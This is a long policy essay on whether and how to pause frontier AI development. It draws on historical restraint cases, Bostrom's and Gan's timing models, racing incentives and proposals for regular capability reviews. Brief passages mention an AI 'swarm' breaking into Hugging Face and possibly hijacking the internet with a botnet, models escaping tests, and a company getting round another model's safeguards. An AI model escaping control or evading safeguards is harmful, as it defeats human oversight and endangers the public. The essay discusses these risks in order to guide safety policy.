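By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and fallout had made testing unpopular. The Soviet Union announced a halt that March, just after finishing a series of tests, but the two Western powers kept testing. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year once talks on a test ban began on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three stopped.

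The countries that paused nuclear testing never signed an agreement to do so. Each monitored the others with its own seismometers and air samples, which could detect large explosions but not small underground ones. Experts from both blocs had proposed a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, but governments could not agree on inspections. They also did not agree on what counted as a test. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which American officials decided were not tests.

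At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing that it would, and carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks of the Soviet Union, and 1962 saw more nuclear tests than any other year.

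The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions for 34 months, but both sides kept designing bombs and preparing to test them. This left an overhang of untested designs, which they began testing when the pause ended. Good monitoring would not have saved the moratorium, since everyone could detect the Soviet tests and the Soviet Union did not try to hide them. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect cheating from a distance. The treaty left underground testing legal, and it has lasted.

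### A ban on germ weapons, and the country that ignored it

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling. It now has 188 parties but no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) credits the convention with helping to keep the world safe, and points out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the convention's first fifty years.

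Their editorial leaves out the treaty's biggest failure. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, signed it, and then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not confirm their suspicions until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories.

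The convention restrained countries that wanted to comply, and it probably helped make germ weapons disreputable. It did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating for well over a decade. The cheating did limited damage because germs can infect the side that uses them and because the Soviet Union already had nuclear missiles. Cheating on an AI pause would matter far more if a secret project could gain a decisive lead.

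### Edited babies

By 2015, CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, had made it plausible to edit human embryos so that later generations would inherit the changes. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad consensus, though laboratory research on embryos could continue. Many countries already had laws against heritable editing, but in others the restraint depended on professional opinion and research ethics committees.

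In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. No inspector had discovered the work. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had objected privately, but none stopped him. Scientists around the world condemned He, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2019 a group of prominent researchers called for a formal global moratorium of perhaps five years, after which countries could make their own decisions, but governments never adopted one.

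The restraint still mostly survived. No comparable case came to light in the following years, even though many laboratories had the skills. The punishment helped. Few people also need editing, because couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have healthy children by screening embryos. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe.

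### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over six months to see how residents would react, and about a quarter said they could never learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

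The ban on supersonic flight over land was the easiest of these rules to enforce, because people on the ground would hear the sonic boom from any violation. It did not stop supersonic flight over the sea, and the Anglo-French Concorde crossed the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003. Concorde used a lot of fuel and its fares were high, so it might have struggled commercially over land even without the ban.

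The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead. The ban had limited speed even though the harm came from noise, so for decades manufacturers had little to gain from building a quieter supersonic aircraft.

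### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

Most molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same ones. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can build yet, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should try to build them, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal.

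The United States Government's 2026 policy counted creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the federal government does not fund it. 虎嗅网 noted that no government had passed a law against it by September 2026. Scientists disagreed about a ban.

Restraint on mirror bacteria comes at the early stage of David Collingridge's dilemma, when change is easy but the need for it is uncertain. No company sells mirror bacteria, and few careers depend on them. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without making a living cell. Restraint will be harder to maintain once a small laboratory can afford to build a mirror bacterium. Early agreement may leave time to set up controls on materials before then, but it is too late to do the same for large language models.

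### How common is restraint?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has argued that cases like these are ordinary. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In another example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also observes that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

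AI Impacts followed this up with a survey of what it calls "resisted technological temptations". AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back over harms that would mostly fall on others. The list is long, but AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* shows only three cases as investigated:

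- Geoengineering, where it puts the value forgone at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power in some countries, at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for covid-19 alone.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, mainly because it is unclear who could have captured the value, as AI Impacts acknowledges in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from selling them two months sooner. The profit that anyone passed up may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies, by contrast, expect to capture much of the value of their technology.

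Nuclear power also shows the limits of local restraint. Italy banned it while France built many reactors, so the ban kept the technology out of Italy but not the rest of the world. Taboos can also end quickly. Climate scientists long avoided publishing on geoengineering, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

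Motives are hard to establish too. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of further cases, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet internet. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the cars' poor batteries would have held them back anyway. If a technology was already failing, its abandonment is weak evidence of deliberate restraint.

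Selection bias makes counting cases even less reliable. Maas points out that people remember the weapons countries built and the treaties that failed, whereas weapons that were never built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology never could have worked. Maas thinks we therefore underestimate how often restraint has succeeded. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, for instance, ended without a bomb.

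The evidence is also biased in the other direction, toward successful restraint, because people who compile lists of restraint look for successes, and secret violations look like successes until somebody exposes them. A writer in 1985 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention in good faith while the Soviet agency Biopreparat was secretly developing biological weapons. These cases therefore don't show how likely a pause is to succeed, but they do refute the claim that useful technologies always go ahead at full speed.

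### How AI compares

| Case | Cost of defecting | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | Commercial value forgone | Safer substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | High: funding and reputation | Moderate: small field, published results | Dozens of laboratories | Large, but years away | Yes: weakened bacteria |
| Gain-of-function research | High with federal funding, low without | Low, and people dispute the definition | Many laboratories | Low | Partly: computer models, safer experiments |
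| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Moderate: bad publicity, and rivals resume | High for large tests, low for small ones | Three states, then four | Very little | Partly: laboratory work |
| Biological weapons | Low if secret | Low | Many states | Very little | Yes: other weapons |
| Heritable genome editing | High: prison and disgrace | Low until someone announces a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Uncertain, perhaps large | Usually: embryo screening |
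| Supersonic flight over land | High: legal penalties | Very high | A few manufacturers | Moderate | Yes: slower aircraft |
| Mirror life | High for scientists who need grants | Low | None yet | Low so far | Yes: mirror molecules without cells |
| Frontier AI | Low without a binding agreement | High for large data centres, low for the work inside | A handful of companies | Very high | Partly: existing models, specialised AI |

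Whether a restraint held seems to have depended more on what a defector stood to gain than on how easily others could detect a violation. The moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed even though tests were easy to see, while the norm against editing embryos has mostly survived despite being easy to break in secret. The two clearest failures involved rival states seeking military advantage. Restraint lasted where most people could get much of what they wanted in another way, or where defectors risked legal penalties and damage to their reputations. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a pause on frontier AI needs to change the incentives as well as detect violations.

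Some features of AI make restraint easier. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Frontier training also takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much space and electricity. In these respects AI is closer to nuclear technology than to gene editing. But it is harder to tell what a data centre is being used for than to find it. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

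AI lacks several features that made other technologies easier to slow or abandon. Maas found that countries and companies gave up technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain and brought in no profit along the way. AI companies sell each model while they build the next, so each model helps pay for another. A thief can also copy a finished model perfectly because it is a file, whereas copying a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and copying a supersonic airliner requires a factory. And AI regulation may have less room for failure. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. AI Impacts therefore warns that AI regulation as successful as nuclear regulation could still be inadequate.

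Public opinion might supply some of the missing pressure. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and a serious AI accident could have a similar effect. The public's reaction would be hard to control. Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors better, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is the closest precedent for a pause among today's AI developers. It too involved a few rivals with large facilities, a vague agreement, and laboratories that kept working throughout. The treaty that followed in 1963 was narrower, but each party could check that the others complied.

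## What would extra time buy, and what would it cost?

The nuclear powers spent much of their 34-month moratorium preparing to test again. AI companies could waste a pause in the same way, so its value depends on how people use it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" By September 2026 he had an answer, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed that alignment researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

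He didn't expect that extra time to come by itself. He worried that in 6–12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

### What restraint is for

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, gives a useful account of where slowing down fits in. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three "security factors":

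- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

At each stage, restraint gives developers time to make sure their next models will be safe, and gives evaluators time to find out what a model does before a stronger one replaces it. AI can speed up alignment research a great deal, but Carlsmith points out that it still matters how much time the AI has. Evaluation also makes restraint more useful, since a company that can't tell how dangerous its models are may stop at the wrong moment or resume too soon.

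Carlsmith complains that some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need it to survive, yet oppose it anyway. He writes that their position in such cases amounts to "our plan is to die". The criticism is fair only if restraint would work, and Carlsmith agrees that the hard questions are practical. He is most confident about "building the brakes", meaning creating the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

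A halt on its own makes nothing safer. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further progress "green-lighting". An international body would find it hard to evaluate and green-light models unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets. But the members can't red-light progress forever either, because algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, any compute the agreement fails to control becomes more dangerous, and the pause may fail before anyone is ready to end it safely.

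### Pause now or pause later?

Amodei's gold-mine argument seems to favour pausing later, since researchers learn more from newer models, which can also do more of the safety research themselves. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) describes people who would pause only when AI reaches human level, because they expect no catastrophic danger before then and want human-level AI to help with the research. Dickens would pause as soon as possible, partly because he expects a later pause to be harder to achieve.

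He is probably right about the technical side. With AI doing more of the research, the frontier would move further during every month of negotiation. Better algorithms would also let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller data centres. And somebody would have to recognise human-level AI promptly.

But if a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to support another one when it would help more. A six-month pause in 2023 could easily have had that effect. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and an early pause uses up political will while there is little of it.

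### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate the best date to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

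If the choice is to launch now or never, and launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. He assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate of one in forty a year. It is worth waiting as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. Some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

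| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. They are short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The table doesn't show how much risk remains at the end of a wait. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula the best time to launch is when it is down to about 19%, because in his model another year of waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Most people would find that level of risk alarming.

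A more detailed version addresses whether to pause early or late. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress while researchers only have systems weaker than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Once they have AGI to work on, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it at scale. Sometimes even speeding up beforehand is worthwhile.

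This plan works only if the developer stops at the planned point. A company that has raced ahead of close rivals may be unable to pause without being overtaken, and the public would then have faced the risks of the race without gaining the safety progress the pause was meant to allow. Bostrom also mostly treats the danger as starting at deployment, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do harm earlier, while researchers are supposed to be studying it.

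He also modelled safety tests and found that, when nobody knows how dangerous a system is, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing the tests and keep working on it if it fails, rather than set a launch date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

By Bostrom's reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone old, sick or poor should usually want an earlier launch than someone young and comfortable. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the accelerationism he found in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried about dying in an AI apocalypse before he turned 65. Bostrom's restriction to people already alive matters even more than the differences between them, since extinction would also prevent all future generations and a delay would not. Bostrom wrote in the paper's online discussion that he would not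 endorse that restricted view all things considered.

### What if companies spent more on safety?

Bostrom takes the speed of safety research as given. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how a regulator could raise it by making a company use its compute differently. His model works like this:

1. A company divides its compute among three uses. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The total amount of compute doubles every six months.
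2. Capability research moves the frontier from an AI that can automate coding to one that beats top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The pace depends on the square root of the compute that capability research gets, so a company that halves its research share finishes only 4.1 months later.
3. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
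4. Danger comes from each month spent at a given level of capability and from each step up to a new level. Added up over the 18 months, it gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. By catastrophe Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI.
5. The regulator sets the shares so as to make *H* as small as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

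At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the regulator moves compute from customers to safety research and keeps the shares constant, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, which lowers the probability to 58%. Doing the safety work earlier lowers it further, to 51%. Under this schedule, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and brings the share back to 5% by the midpoint of capability development. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against all later hazards, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the full-speed probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the cumulative hazard falls by a little under half.

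None of this requires a pause, since capability research keeps its 50% of compute and every milestone arrives on time. Within this budget, slowing research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. With six times the budget, slowing research becomes worthwhile. At that size, the best plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30% risk, while plans that also delay the frontier by three to five months leave 15–21%.

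Gan's results depend heavily on inputs he assumed. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a regime of safety cases would lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. A year of ordinary safety work in his model therefore removes nearly two thirds of all later danger, an effect nobody has measured. He also assumes the initial compute shares, that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development, and that danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If danger continues after that point, a plan with fixed shares and the same budget leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

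The model is most useful for showing when delay would be worthless. If safety research produces no new knowledge, slowing down only raises the risk by adding months with dangerous AI models. A regulator may also choose the wrong shares if they don't know that safety work can make AI models more capable.

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), has a result that favours pausing early. In his full-speed scenario the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, so waiting a year at the start adds very little danger. But the baseline assumes that what researchers learn from the early models stays fully useful for the later ones. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that such lessons would have been nearly worthless. The strength of the case for an early pause depends largely on whether researchers can apply what they learn to stronger models.

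### What companies would do with the time themselves

In Gan's model, the company does what the regulator says. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose for themselves how to divide their resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for safety.

When more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Past a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

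In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies left to themselves may spend the extra time on speed. Limits on compute can also make AGI less safe when there are only a few companies, because companies with more resources have room for safety work as well as speed. In a crowded race, extra resources add to the risk. A company that can convincingly promise to go slower can get its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The model gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't be used to work out how many companies are too many.

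### Counting the lives lost to delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, as Amodei expects, delaying it would cause many more deaths like his. About 62 million people die each year.

Suppose that AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its launch, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. During a one-year delay, 62 million people would die whom AI would have saved. Each percentage point by which the delay reduced the risk of a failed launch would save 82 million lives on average. Waiting is therefore better if the year lowers the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions; it ignores the small overlap between the two groups of deaths.

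| What a year's delay does | Lives lost to the delay | Expected lives saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk from 10% to 9% | 62 million | 82 million | Wait |
| Lowers the risk from 10% to 9.5% | 62 million | 41 million | Launch |
| Lowers the risk from 10% to 9.5%, and AI would have prevented only a quarter of deaths in its first year | 16 million | 41 million | Wait |
| Lowers the risk from 25% to 10%, Gan's lower case for a year's pause | 62 million | 1.2 billion | Wait |
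| Leaves the risk at 10%, because nobody learns anything | 62 million | 0 | Launch |

The most important unknown is how much safety an extra year would add, and guesses differ by far more than the 0.76 points that separate the two choices. The assumption about medicine also matters. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Superintelligence might speed up these steps, but factories and hospitals would still take time to build.

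Counting years of life instead of lives favours waiting, unless AI ends ageing, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, and a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom overstates the harm of a short delay because he assumes that one person in forty dies each year. The real figure is about one in 130, since much of the world's population is young. Using that figure would lengthen the shorter waits in his table.

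### The economic cost

The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour could raise economic growth at least tenfold, so stopping AI would eventually mean stopping nearly all growth. It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

That is a good argument against a permanent ban. A one-year pause would delay the new growth by a year, which is expensive, but the world would still get to enjoy it afterwards. People could also keep using the models they already have. In 1880 nobody had reason to fear that the next generator would endanger everyone on Earth, so the comparison should convince only people who think the same of the next AI model.

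### Would progress jump when a pause ends?

During a pause in training, factories keep making chips and people keep having ideas. The overhang objection is that these chips and ideas pile up unused and cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. If a company's compute keeps doubling every six months, it will have four times as much after a year's pause. Its next model could then be four times as large as its last, with no model of intermediate size for anyone to learn from.

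Stockpiled chips would normally let the company catch up, at most, to where it would have been without the pause. In the worst case, the pause would delay the intermediate models but barely delay the dangerous ones, which would waste the gold mine that Amodei describes and give society less time to adapt to each advance. The size of this problem depends on what the pause covers. Companies could use the spare chips to serve customers or do safety research, and an agreement could limit the size of the first training runs afterwards. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they expected a long halt. A backlog of unused ideas is harder to prevent, because researchers can keep refining algorithms without a large training run.

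The blog post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* dismisses the chip overhang as small compared with the acceleration that will come when AI research no longer needs people. But automated researchers run on chips too, so a stockpile built up during a pause could make that acceleration worse.

Gan notes that, under his assumptions, an early pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because a company that comes out of the pause with more compute spends fewer months at each dangerous level of capability. This follows because he assumes that each step up in capability is equally dangerous whether a company takes it quickly or slowly. People who worry about overhang think quick steps are more dangerous, because evaluators have less time to notice trouble.

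### Would AI development resume in a worse state?

A pause that binds only the careful companies gives others time to catch up. Gan's 12-month limit on delays represents this danger, since the AI Futures Project judged that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The leading American companies are much closer together, so one that pauses alone has far less time. If a careless developer reaches the frontier first, the delay may have raised the risk. Carlsmith also worries about losing ground to authoritarian governments and about concentrating power in whoever runs the pause.

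The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a broader argument against stopping in a post called "Press Play To Continue". He thinks AI development has been fairly lucky so far, because companies use their chips about as fast as they get them, leaving little overhang of unused chips, several companies are competing, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he treats a pause as "resampling", a second draw from all the ways AI development could go, with a good chance of a worse result.

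The blog post answers that the point of a pause is to use the time to improve the situation. Its writer also doubts that the current situation is so good, because competition drives the race and nobody has solved alignment. In a reply, Leicht agreed that he hadn't developed the resampling idea well, and explained how resampling could happen. He argued that a pause would hit AI companies and their investors hard, and that some of their chips would go to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI is possible, so governments and other groups might pursue it by different methods, perhaps in secret and without the large chip supply chain that makes today's developers easy to watch.

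This worry is plausible for a pause of several years, but it hardly applies to a delay of a few months, which would leave the companies, their staff and the supply chain in place. Also, resampling is a bad idea only if the present course is better than average, so someone who expects the present course to end in catastrophe should favor resampling.

Leicht's political argument is harder to answer. He expects any pause that gets through Congress to be "second best", binding only the United States and lacking the export controls and limits on internal use that would make it useful. He thinks many of its supporters would simply dislike AI and would back a pause without those provisions. His critic expects national-security officials to resist a one-sided pause and push for an international one, which Leicht calls an "incredibly specific prediction". A commenter points out that the proposed data-centre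 moratorium already has a clause on export controls. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* doesn't treat fast development as safe, but it predicts that any pause run by committee would be short-lived and would create destructive incentives while it lasted. The market creates such incentives too. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, companies may race even when they would all be better off slowing down.

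## How would a regular review of AI capabilities be designed?

People who disagree about a pause often disagree about the facts, such as how fast models are improving and whether safety research is keeping up. Governments have mostly learned such facts from what companies chose to publish. In a regular review, outsiders would ask every frontier developer the same questions on a known schedule. Politicians would also have a deadline for making a decision, with the evidence ready. Repeated reviews would give the reviewers practice and teach them whom to call at each company in an emergency, such as a model escaping from a test.

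How much of this a review achieves depends on some design choices. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers most of them. It is a blueprint for a US law under which federal examiners would hold the largest developers to minimum safety standards. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a simpler plan published the same month by the think tank Third Way, argues that no frontier model should reach the public until reviewers have judged it safe.

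### A model, a company or the whole field?

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether its developer acted on the results. ARI would therefore have government testers test the models while a separate team examines how each company works, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest American banks. The testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company doing anything about it, and the examiners might discover that the company had never run its own tests.

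Neither team would be well placed to notice that five companies had each automated a little more of their research. Noticing that requires a review of the whole field, and ARI wants the government to publish combined figures every year. Such a review can't stop any particular model, but it is the best way to find out whether AI progress is speeding up.

Sexton wants evaluations throughout development but focuses on the verdict before public release. A review at that point would be too late for some dangers. For example, it would not have covered the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. ARI's rules would apply to models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

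ARI would cover only developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only the largest training runs reach that size today. As algorithms improve, smaller runs will produce equally capable models, so the regulator would have to keep adjusting the computing threshold and eventually define a frontier model by what it can do.

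### Information or permission

A review could merely inform the company and the legislature, or it could bar the company from continuing until the reviewers agree.

A review that only informs is much easier to set up than a gate, which companies must pass before proceeding. Nobody has to define "safe" in law, and companies have less reason to hide things from reviewers who can't stop them. But a company in a close race can ignore the findings and continue. A gate prevents that. However, every week of review then costs the company a lot of money, so it will lobby over the criteria, the staff and the verdict. Reviewers at a gate are also more likely to be blamed for approving a model that does terrible harm than for holding back a harmless one, because everyone will hear about the harm and few people will notice the lost benefits.

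Sexton wants AI models to require approval in advance, and compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles and regulators mostly check afterwards, so medicines are a better one. He complains that two proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would create private auditors without requiring anyone to decide in advance whether to block a model.

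ARI's plan falls between the two. Each developer would publish a safety framework that meets federal standards and states the conditions under which it would stop development or deployment, but would not need a licence for each model. Examiners would check whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. A routine review would therefore stop development or deployment only if it found a violation, an imminent danger or a dispute about safeguards.

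Sexton's best argument is that the United States already has an improvised gate. A June 2026 order made Anthropic suspend its best models, including Fable 5, after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, in Sexton's view, but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A company can't prepare for a review like that, and the public doesn't learn from it whether the model is safe.

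### How old is the verdict?

Reviews can take place on fixed dates or after particular events. Fixed dates are predictable, and a review can start without anyone admitting that something is wrong, but a company could finish a dangerous model just after a review. Reviews triggered by events track the danger more closely, provided that somebody recognises the event. Amodei's proposal ties risk assessments to new models, so a company that kept training the same model for a year could argue that it had never started a new one. A rise in capability is a harder trigger to dispute, but using it makes the schedule depend on how well reviewers can measure capability.

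A simple formula helps compare schedules. Let *r* be the interval between reviews, *t* the time reviewers take to report, and *d* the time capability takes to double, all in months.

1. Reviewers examine the frontier on 1 January and report *t* months later.
2. They examine it again *r* months after the first examination, and need another *t* months to report.
3. Until that second report, everyone relies on the January findings, which by then are *r* + *t* months old.
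4. Over that time, capability has grown by a factor of 2<sup>(*r* + *t*)/*d*</sup>.

For illustration, the table uses both the recent doubling time for the length of software tasks (about four months) and the older one (seven months).

| Reviews | Time to report | Age of findings when the next report arrives | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
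| Yearly | 3 months | 15 months | 13.5 times | 4.4 times |
| Yearly | 1 month | 13 months | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |

Suppose the best model in January can complete 12-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every four months. With yearly reviews and a three-month wait for each report, officials would rely on the January finding until the next report arrived 15 months later, when models could complete tasks of about 160 hours, or four working weeks. With quarterly reviews and a one-month wait, the next report would arrive after four months, when models could complete 24-hour tasks.

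These are worst cases, since a report is only *t* months out of date on the day it appears. Capability also increases in jumps, as companies finish new models, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, so the formula is better for choosing a schedule than for forecasting.

Slow reporting makes reviews out of date just as infrequent reviewing does. Monthly reviews that take three months to report are no more up to date than quarterly reviews that take one. If a report takes longer than the doubling time, the growth will exceed a factor of two however frequent the reviews are. For a review triggered by an event, *r* is the longest time the event could go unnoticed.

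If the review acts as a gate, a company can't use its new model until the reviewers reach a decision, but it can continue its other research.

### Quarterly figures on AI doing AI research

ARI's plan covers five risk areas, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, autonomy (including loss of control), and automated AI research. Regulators could add areas but not remove any. Only automated research would have its own reporting system. Each developer would file figures every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted this system from the rules that require companies listed on US stock markets to file quarterly accounts and report major events promptly.

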